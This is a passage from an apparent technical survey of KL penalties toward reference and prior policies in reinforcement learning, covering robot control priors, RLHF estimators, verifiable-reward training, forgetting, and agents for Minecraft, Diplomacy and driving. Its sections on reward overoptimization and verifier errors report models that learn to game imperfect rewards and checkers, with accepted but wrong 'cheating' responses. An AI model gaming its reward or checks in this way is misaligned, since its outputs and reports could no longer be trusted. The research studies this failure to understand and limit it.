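The researchers then reused both priors for a harder task with one fixed sequence of four targets. Each correct target earned a reward of 10, and completing the sequence earned another 50. Before training on this task, the LSTM prior had an average return of 82, compared with 34 for the prior without memory. Both priors sped up learning considerably, but the LSTM prior helped more.

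This test favored memory because the training pattern made the rewarded sequence likely. The agents also started from the prior's network weights and were penalized for departing from the prior, so the faster learning can't be credited to the penalty alone.

### When the average is useless

A robot's actions are usually continuous, and its default policy is often a single Gaussian. Suppose −1 means turning left and +1 means turning right, and the default policy lacks the information the agent uses to choose between them. Tirumala and colleagues explain that the Gaussian then has to cover both actions, which makes its most likely action 0, halfway between them. That action may be useless whichever way the robot needs to turn.

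Using a single Gaussian as the default also raises the penalty. If the agent's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 around −1 or +1, the best single Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 1, and the penalty is 2.3 nats for either turn. A default with two narrow peaks would reduce the penalty to only 0.69 nats, all of it due to the information hidden from the default.

However, a prior that fits the old tasks better does not always help more on a new one. Tirumala and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each action is a point on a plane and each of four tasks rewards points in different places. A mixture of Gaussians fitted the four solutions almost perfectly, while a single round Gaussian covered them loosely. On a fifth task, whose best point was elsewhere, the single Gaussian was the better prior when training lasted only ten iterations. They argue more generally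 that narrowing the search helps only if the remaining space contains the new task's solution.

### Two-level priors

A prior can represent several distinct actions if it has two levels. The high-level policy πᴴ chooses a latent variable z, a list of numbers that acts as an internal command. The low-level policy πᴸ turns z and the current observations into an action. In the turning example, different values of z could produce left and right turns, so the prior's distribution over actions would have two peaks even though each level outputs a single Gaussian.

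The divergence between two such policies is hard to compute, because many values of z can lead to the same action. Tirumala and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, where x is the history:

KL( π(a|x) || π₀(a|x) ) ≤ KL( πᴴ(z|x) || π₀ᴴ(z|x) ) + E[ KL( πᴸ(a|z,x) || π₀ᴸ(a|z,x) ) ]

The right-hand side is the divergence between the two policies' joint distributions over z and a. It equals the divergence between their action distributions plus the expected divergence between their distributions over z given the action. The second term cannot be negative, which proves the bound. This version can therefore penalize the agent too much, since an unusual z adds to the penalty even if it leads to an ordinary action.

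If the agent and the prior share a low-level policy, the last term is zero and the agent is penalized only for unusual commands. The shared policy then holds reusable skills, such as walking or pushing, so a new task needs only a new high-level policy. On a task in which the ant pushed a box to a target, the average divergence was 2.64 with a two-level prior and 11.35 with a single-Gaussian prior. Tirumala and colleagues also plotted the agent's actions for different goals and found several peaks, which the two-level prior matched better than the single-Gaussian prior did.

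Two-level priors sped up learning considerably when the task changed from one target to three, and from delivering two boxes to bringing them together. The single-Gaussian prior slowed learning in the second case. Some of the priors were poor to begin with, and discarding them improved the results. Part of the two-level priors' advantage may come from having fewer parameters to train, since the shared skills stayed fixed.

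Fixed skills can also limit an agent. In one transfer task, the ant had to jump across gaps of varying width, and its walking skills were enough only for the small ones. An agent with its own low-level policy, which it could change with a penalty for doing so, eventually did better than one restricted to the shared skills. Having two levels also gave no advantage when the ant had to visit targets in sequence, and Tirumala and colleagues could not explain why.

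An earlier paper, *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019), found that reusing skills was not enough. The ant first learned to move a box or go to a target, and then had to do both. Transfer succeeded only when the low-level policy received the box's position and the KL penalty stayed in place on the new task. The agents that failed usually reached the target but could not move the box properly.

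### Skill priors and how much history they need

A skill prior gives the probability of each skill in a given situation. In *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) compared several priors that differed only in their inputs. They proved that giving a prior more inputs can increase the difference between what it receives in training and what it receives in a new task, and never reduces it. But they also proved that extra inputs let the prior match the original behavior more closely.

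The first test was a maze with several corridors. In the training data, the agent visited two corridors in any order, and the new tasks required visiting two or four in a particular order. In the second test, the training data showed a robot stacking two blocks, with the lighter on the heavier, and the new task was to stack four. All the priors imitated the same policy.

| Input to the skill prior | KL from the original policy (maze) | Two corridors | Four corridors | Four blocks |
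|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.81 | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| Current and previous step | 0.22 | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.12 | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Last 20 steps | 0.11 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Learned selection from the last 20 steps | 0.16 | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
| No learned prior | n/a | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |
| Expert's return | n/a | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The prior with the longest fixed history matched the original policy best but transferred badly. One extra step of history was far better than none or twenty. Memory helped Tirumala and colleagues' agent because the order of targets carried over to the new task, but most details in a long history do not carry over.

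Salter and colleagues therefore let the prior learn how much weight to give each input and rewarded it for concentrating on a few. This gave the best average result on all three tasks. The prior relied mainly on recent actions and ignored much of the other input. Minimum description length control, from the previous section, similarly penalizes the default policy for complexity.

Another experiment tested the single-Gaussian problem directly. A one-level prior with one extra step of history averaged 0.06 on the two-corridor task, compared with 0.80 for the two-level version, and its agent often stood still where corridors met. A two-level prior with the penalty applied to actions rather than skills scored 0.75. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prior's ability to represent several distinct actions, and another way of representing them might work as well.

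Salter and colleagues cloned the skills from scripted experts, so these are imitation priors. They argue that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent could have supplied the same data. That assumption is reasonable for comparing inputs, but real agents are often far from optimal, and these experiments don't test how well a prior learned from suboptimal agents transfers.

### Football, soccer and later robots

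The most ambitious use of these priors was in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever et al., 2021), which combined imitation with reinforcement learning in three stages to train simulated humanoids to play football in teams of two. The first stage used about 1 hour and 45 minutes of human motion capture to train a low-level controller that turned 60-number commands into human-like movements. The second used reinforcement learning to train an expert for each of four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target.

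Next, they distilled each expert into a prior that was not given the drill's specific target. The dribbling prior kept the ball close without heading in a set direction, and the shooting prior did not receive the position of the goal. In the final stage, players learned the full game with a KL penalty toward a weighted mixture of the four priors.

A mixture of priors lets a player switch between skills with little penalty. The penalty toward the mixture is never more than the penalty toward any one prior plus log(1/w), where w is that prior's weight. With four equally weighted priors, a player that exactly matches one drill's prior incurs a penalty of at most 1.39 nats per step, however different the other drills are. The trained players seemed to switch. Their behavior was closest on average to the prior for following, but around a kick it moved away from that prior and toward the three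 that involved the ball.

Without the drill priors, all three populations of players learned poor ways of moving. Players in two populations rolled across the pitch, and those in the third ran but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. They all still had the controller trained on human motion, so restricting players to movements built from human data was not enough to make them play like people. The drill priors, which were learned from reward, supplied much of what was missing, but they were not enough by themselves either. Players that had them but received rewards only for goals moved slowly and could not get up after a fall.

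Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler version on real robots. They trained one policy to get up and another to score against an opponent that could barely stand. They then trained a new agent to play one-on-one soccer, with a KL penalty that pulled it toward the scoring policy when it was upright and toward the get-up policy otherwise. This required no information asymmetry because both reference policies were fixed.

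The penalty was also temporary. The training objective was (1 − λ) times the expected Q-value minus λ times the divergence. When the agent's predicted return was below a set threshold, λ rose toward 1 and the agent mostly imitated the old skill. Above the threshold, λ fell to 0, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning.

On the real robot, the resulting policy walked 181% faster than a scripted controller, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. Agents trained without the skill penalty failed. Those rewarded only for goals rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, while those trained with the full set of rewards, which included a penalty for lying on the ground, got up and stood still.

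The skills may have influenced the final policy even after the penalty disappeared. That policy varied its walking a great deal but got up in much the same way each time. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that the early penalty may have led it to get up this way, though the robot may also have few good ways to get up.

Two robot systems from the previous section, Rudin and colleagues' parkour robot from 2025 and *AlphaNIST* from 2026, do not use a lasting default policy. Neither was tested with an information-limited default, so they do not show that one would have failed. But an agent that can keep practicing every old task has less need for a penalty to preserve what it learned.

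## The penalty toward the base model in language-model training

To preserve what a language model has already learned, developers usually keep a frozen copy of an existing model as the reference policy and penalize the model in training for departing from it. A robot can keep its old skills by practicing them alongside new ones, but developers can rarely do this with a language model, because it learns far more from its training text than anyone could list and rehearse.

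### From control theory to human feedback

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the penalty to control theory of the mid-2000s. In work by Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov, a KL penalty discourages a controller from pushing a system away from how it would move on its own. Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the idea to sequence models in 2017. Their *Sequence Tutor* trained a network to predict the next note in existing melodies, then rewarded it for following rules of music theory while penalizing departures from the original network, which served as an imitation prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that Jaques and colleagues first called the method "conservative fine-tuning" and later "KL-control".

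In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with human judgments of text, in what became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual pipeline has four stages:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on examples of good responses, still by predicting tokens.
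3. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the model's expected score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference.

The reward model usually converts scores into a predicted preference like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ) )

If response A scores one point higher than response B, we should expect people to prefer A about 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the penalty for a divergence of 10 nats cancels one point. The scores are uncertain because people often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

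The reference is normally the model from which reinforcement learning starts, which can be a checkpoint from any training stage. Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained model. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, used the model from the SFT stage. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in some experiments and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B in others. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) started from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using 800,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The phrase "penalty toward the base model" therefore covers references trained in quite different ways, including some that reinforcement learning has already shaped.

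### Computing the penalty token by token

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training uses the responses the model generates to estimate the divergence. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio between the trained and base models is a sum over tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators. For a sampled token, let ρ be the reference's probability divided by the policy's:

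K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Suppose the policy chooses evenly between a rare word and a common one, to which the reference gives 1% and 99%.

| Sampled word | Policy | Reference | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 50% | 1% | 3.91 | 2.93 |
| Common | 50% | 99% | −0.68 | 0.30 |
| Average | | | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Both estimators average to the true divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator can give the wrong gradient even if its average is correct.

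The gradient depends on where the KL estimate is applied. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward, so the learning algorithm treated it as part of the score. Other methods add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, made this second approach popular. Direct differentiation misses part of the policy's effect on the penalty, because changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples.

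Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the policy-first penalty. If K1 is in the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero because the token probabilities sum to one, so it adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, using K1 in the loss made training unstable at several settings and otherwise performed about as well as no penalty.

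Using K3 in the reward was worse, and training collapsed partly or completely at every β tested. A likely reason is that K3 penalizes the policy for moving back toward the reference. When the policy samples a token that the reference favors 100 times as much, K1 is −4.6, which acts as a bonus, while K3 is 94.4, a heavy penalty. The policy therefore learns to avoid tokens that the reference would have chosen.

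Training was stable with K3 in the loss, but at each token K3 has the same gradient as the reference-first penalty. For a single decision, following this gradient leads to the reference-first optimum, which for the robot vacuum cleaner was quite different from the policy-first optimum.

K1 in the reward also produced better models. At β = 0.05, it outperformed K3 in the loss for Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 6% on mathematics, the subject of training, and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so by 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Two training runs with the same reference and β can therefore constrain the model quite differently.

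### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. For example, a model could maximize its reward by answering every request for a poem with the same top-scoring poem, which would make it of little use to anyone who wanted a variety of poems.

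With the penalty, the optimal policy π⋆ follows the exponential formula from the first section, which has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π⋆ is the posterior. The "evidence" is the assumption that the response is good according to the reward. For the robot vacuum cleaner, the prior odds of turning are 1 to 99. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies these odds by about 22,000, which gives posterior odds of about 222 to 1, or the 99.6% probability found earlier.

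Maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(π || π⋆), which is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. This distinguishes two ways training can fail, since the posterior may describe the wrong behavior or training may approximate it badly. It also connects RLHF to methods that never update the model, such as generating several responses from the reference model and discarding the unacceptable ones.

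Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximization without a divergence term degenerates, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This is good evidence that matching a distribution preserves fluency and variety. It gives less guidance on how to choose the distribution, which still depends on the reward.

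The Bayesian reading treats the exponentiated reward as a likelihood, but probability theory does not determine β, and halving β has the same effect as counting every piece of evidence twice. The reading also assumes that the reward is sound evidence, so a reward model's mistakes update the policy just as its correct judgments do. Finally, it assumes that the reference's probabilities are sensible prior beliefs about good responses, although a base model's probabilities mostly reflect how often people write something.

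The model must also be able to represent the posterior, and training must be able to find it. Dymetman studies this assumption when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The penalized optimum's odds of being correct are then exp(1/β) times the reference's. If the reference is correct 10% of the time, the optimum is correct 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99% at β = 0.15. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference with incorrect responses removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. Among all policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest policy-first divergence from the reference.

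Without a penalty, every policy that is always right earns the same reward, including one that repeats a single correct answer. A penalty with a small coefficient β makes the filtered model the best of these policies, but only if the network can represent it. Otherwise, training selects among imperfect policies, and a small β makes that selection depend mostly on accuracy.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. When β is below about 0.06, the repetitive policy scores higher on the penalized objective. Lowering β to approximate the filtered model more closely can therefore favor a policy that is further from it.

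Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model during RLHF, a pattern that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022.

### Overoptimizing an imperfect reward

The same square root appears in the best-known early measurements of what happens when the reward is wrong. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the large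 model's score under reinforcement learning followed a curve of the form

score = d ( a − b log d )

where a and b are fitted constants. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given divergence. It worked much like stopping training early. On this evidence, the penalty can keep a policy from going too far, but it does not make each nat of departure more useful.

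Later work finds the same rise and fall with automated checkers, and shows that it depends on the starting policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied checkers that accept every correct response but also some incorrect ones. In a small simulated problem, the paper varied the share of the starting policy's accepted responses that were wrong. With a share of 10%, the acceptance rate and true correctness both rose. With 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

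They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used true correctness labels for a random quarter of accepted responses, 95.2% were correct.

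### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a check, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Since 2025, developers have disagreed about whether such training still needs a penalty toward the base model.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. The paper argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without changing it much, but a model learning to reason at length may have to diverge far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. The method also replaces the learned reward model, which a policy can exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise.

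Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, *DAPO* scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's earlier method had scored 47% with the same base model, and the paper's plain GRPO run scored 30%. A strong result therefore did not require a penalty. The reported breakdown of the improvement covers changes such as better sampling and the handling of overlong answers, but it does not test the penalty separately, so it does not show whether removing the penalty helped.

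*DAPO* still limits individual updates. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it is 28% higher than under the policy that generated the data. This trust region moves as that policy is updated, so the changes accumulate. Sixteen successive increases of 28% would raise a token's probability from 1% to 52%.

Reasoning models also may not have to move as far from the reference as claimed. The filtered model's divergence from the reference is −log of the reference's success rate, which is 2.3 nats if the reference solves a problem one time in ten and 9.2 nats if it succeeds one time in 10,000. A model can learn to be right without diverging more than this over a whole response. Any further divergence comes from favoring some correct responses over others, which may be useful if it produces a way of reasoning that also works on new problems.

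Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. They were training models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms. With that coefficient, a true divergence of 100 nats would reduce the reward by only 0.01. However, their loss used the K3 estimator, which is about 10,000 for a token that is 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy. The penalty on that token is then about 1, which may explain why such a small coefficient had an effect. The evidence is one pair of training curves, and Liao and colleagues suggest that the result may be specific to this kind of task.

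Shah and colleagues found a more general reason to keep a penalty: it can stabilize training on responses from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Large training runs often use such a copy so that generation and learning can happen at the same time. In several such runs, on arithmetic puzzles and competition mathematics, training was unstable without a penalty, but either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it, with a coefficient of 0.005 on the puzzles. When the model learned only from responses its current version generated, larger penalties mostly reduced performance.

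A penalty cannot make up for a bad enough reward. Jin and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence in its own code, without checking whether the code worked. With one measure of confidence, accuracy on a programming benchmark peaked at 15.2%, then fell to 9.3% by step 200, and responses shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the decline was slower, but by step 80 accuracy had still fallen from 15.0% to 13.0% and responses were down to about 1,460 tokens. The two final accuracies come from different steps, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of the penalty.

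For the other three measures of confidence, the penalty slightly raised final accuracy in two cases (from 13.9% to 14.2% and from 13.3% to 14.1%) and lowered it in the third (from 13.9% to 12.7%). The quality of the reward mattered much more than the penalty in the same study. GRPO with rewards from real tests and no penalty stayed stable, with an accuracy of 15.4% and responses of about 5,300 tokens at step 100.

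Moya and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient. The divergence can then never exceed the rise in the acceptance rate divided by β:

KL(π || π₀) ≤ ( acceptance now − acceptance at the start ) / β

A limit on the KL divergence from the reference also limits cheating, meaning responses that are accepted but wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of cheating can differ from its value under the reference by at most √(KL/2). If acceptance rises from 50% to 100% at β = 0.5, the divergence is at most 1 nat, so the probability of cheating can change by at most 71 percentage points. At β = 0.005, the limit on the divergence is 100 nats, which gives no useful limit on cheating because √(KL/2) exceeds 100 percentage points once the divergence passes 2 nats.

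The limit applies equally to increases and decreases. The penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so it is the same regardless of which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction, and that no method that relies only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee less cheating without losing correct responses.

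Undetected cheats earn the same reward as correct responses, so at the ideal optimum given by the exponential formula, the two keep the relative proportions they had under the reference model. Real training can depart from this because all responses share the same network, and an update that makes one response more likely can also make others more likely. Even at the ideal optimum, the penalty protects against cheating only to the extent that the reference model favors correct responses over cheats.

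### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also keep a model close to its starting point without any penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL term. They measured forgetting by testing unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between learning the new task and forgetting, so that neither method could appear to forget less just because it had learned less.

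Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks while barely changing performance on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, most clearly in mathematics. In a robotics test, Shenfeld and colleagues trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved the old skills better.

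A smaller experiment, which could be run to completion, tested what predicts forgetting. A network first learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognize items of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so there were many perfect solutions. Reinforcement learning could settle on any of them, while supervised training had to match one arbitrary choice of labels.

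The reference-first divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot the clothing task. The policy-first divergence explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. The relationship was weaker for the language models, at 71%.

The network forgot even less after supervised training on perfect labels, computed to be as close as possible to its original predictions, than it did after reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that forgetting depends more on the training target than on the algorithm, at least in the small experiment.

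The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own current outputs. This makes some of the things it already does more common, whereas supervised examples can pull it toward text it would almost never write. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its mistakes, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two factors separately on the chemistry questions. An on-policy method that used only correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that used fixed examples of both correct and incorrect responses behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

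They also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest policy-first divergence from the start. If the network can represent every distribution, that policy is the filtered model, reached here without a penalty. Every fully correct policy earns the same reward, so training arrives at this one because of the path it takes. Real training may take a different path. Plain gradient steps on the score of each answer boost the more common correct answers more, which narrows the policy more than the theorem implies.

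*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result for Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B learned an arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 percentage points on the game and lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. GRPO gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on average. The researchers also compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 and found that the penalty made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow precise instructions.

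Chen and colleagues found, however, that divergence from the initial model does not always predict forgetting. Their results also suggest that the target distribution does not fully explain it. In one experiment, they sampled responses from the initial model, kept the correct ones and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This filtering produces samples from the fully correct distribution nearest to the initial model, yet the trained models forgot a lot. They forgot little or nothing when the researchers generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data. Repeated training on a fixed set may push a model further toward those particular responses than the target distribution requires.

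These results make it harder to measure how strongly the penalty anchors a model, because a model that stays close to its reference after penalized reinforcement learning might have stayed just as close without the penalty. Showing that the penalty made the difference requires a comparison run with β = 0 and a similar gain in reward.

### How the language-model penalty differs from control priors

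In control tasks, researchers withhold information from the default policy so that it cannot simply copy the agent. In language-model training, the reference model normally receives the same prompt and preceding tokens as the model being trained, and developers instead prevent copying by freezing the reference model's weights.

Another difference is that a language model starts as a copy of its reference, with a divergence of zero, so the penalty can only keep it near the reference or pull it back after it moves away. A control agent with random initial weights starts far from a useful prior, and the penalty pulls it toward behavior it has not yet learned.

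| Method | Reference during training | Information the reference receives | Where the policy starts | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distral | Trained alongside the task policies | Everything except the task | From scratch | Transfer between tasks |
| Galashov and colleagues' default policies | Trained alongside the agent | A chosen part of what the agent observes | From scratch | Exploration when rewards are sparse |
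| Tirumala and colleagues' priors, reused on a new task | Fixed | A chosen part of what the agent observes | Sometimes with the prior's weights or skills | Transfer and exploration |
| Haarnoja and colleagues' soccer skills | Fixed, with a penalty that fades | No deliberate restriction | As a new agent | Avoiding poor solutions, such as rolling to the ball |
| RLHF | Fixed | The same as the policy | As a copy of the reference | Fluency, variety and protection against a faulty reward |
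| Training on checkable answers, where developers keep the penalty | Usually fixed | The same as the policy | As a copy of the reference | Stable training |

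## Anchoring control agents to policies learned by imitation

Some control agents go through the same training stages as a language model, first imitation and then reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The imitation prior can preserve skills the agent has not yet had a chance to use, and it can steer the agent toward human habits that the reward does not include. It can also be badly wrong in situations missing from the recordings.

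### Minecraft skills that pay off late

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. The agent saw the same screen as a person and used a mouse and keyboard, choosing an action 20 times a second. At that rate, collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random policy that attacked half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

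Online videos of the game don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play, recorded their keypresses, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this footage to infer actions from video. The network could use later frames as well as earlier ones, which made the task much easier than predicting a player's next move. It then labeled about 70,000 hours of online video. A second network, the foundation model, learned to predict the labeled actions from past frames alone. It built an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Training it further to imitate videos about the start of a new game produced an early-game model that built 2.5 times as many tables as the foundation model.

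The reinforcement-learning task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, and the agent earned a reward for each item in the long chain this requires, including wooden and stone tools, a furnace, smelted iron and diamonds. The penalty toward the frozen imitation policy was reference-first. Its coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which left it at about 0.03. Baker and colleagues used this schedule because a high coefficient kept the agent from pursuing the reward and a low one failed to protect its skills. The penalty also replaced the usual entropy bonus, because acting at random in Minecraft would almost never lead to anything new.

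An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. One that started from the foundation model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but never to smelt iron. The agent that started from the early-game model learned every step up to making a diamond pickaxe. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal reached these three milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

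Without the KL term, the early-game agent stalled after 100,000 of about 1.4 million episodes. It learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the same items the early-game model could already obtain before reward training. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The imitation policy had learned from videos of people using furnaces, but the agent gets no reward for smelting until it has gathered everything it needs to smelt. Until then, updates that improve its log-chopping can destroy the smelting skill.

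If the penalty applies only to the agent's own experience, as is usual, it can't directly preserve the agent's ability to smelt iron, because the agent has not yet reached a furnace with iron ore. It must preserve that ability indirectly, by keeping the whole network close to its original form.

Each result in this comparison comes from one training run, and the run without a penalty used about a seventh of the standard learning rate. At the standard rate, the agent trained without a penalty did even worse and never learned to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevents destructive updates early in training. It therefore probably helped in two ways, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from preventing forgetting.

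### Choosing among conventions

Imitation priors serve a different purpose for agents that learn by playing against copies of themselves. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go without human data. But in games that also require cooperation, several conventions may work equally well, and agents trained by self-play can learn one that no person uses.

In Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time and compete for a majority of 34 supply centers. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk to each other. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an earlier agent, DORA, that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone other than copies of itself.

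*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead started from a policy cloned from human games. Before each move, the method searched for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and penalized strategies for their KL divergence from the cloned policy. It predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played substantially better. The 2022 work used the penalty during reinforcement learning as well as search.

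A simple traffic example shows why a policy trained with even a weak KL penalty can settle on the human convention. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to its left or its right. Both earn 1 if they make the same choice and −1 if they collide. The reference policy, cloned from people, keeps right 99% of the time. An untrained policy picks each side half the time. When it plays a copy of itself, both choices earn the same on average, so even a tiny penalty moves it toward keeping right. Once the copies mostly keep right, keeping right also earns more reward.

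If the copies have already settled on keeping left, they would still keep left about 96% of the time under a reference-first penalty with β = 0.075, because a car that switched alone would nearly always crash. The penalty can easily determine which convention forms, but it may be too weak to change an existing one, which is a reason to apply it from the start of training.

### How much human driving an anchor needs

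Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data such an anchor needs. They cloned four anchors from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The anchors learned only from the expert human driver of the car that made each recording.

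The driving policy started from random weights. It trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in a simulator where copies of it controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with no reward for staying in lane, yielding or keeping a comfortable distance. A reference-first penalty with a fixed β of 0.075 pulled the policy toward the frozen anchor in the situations the policy encountered.

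In the main test, the policy controlled one car while all other road users replayed their recorded movements. The score was the share of 10,000 new scenes in which the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counted as at-fault if the car drove into something in front of it.

| Human driving behind the anchor | Anchor's own score | Trained policy's score | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
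|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.967 | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 0.242 | 0.941 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.371 | 0.968 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.538 | 0.973 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.666 | 0.976 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

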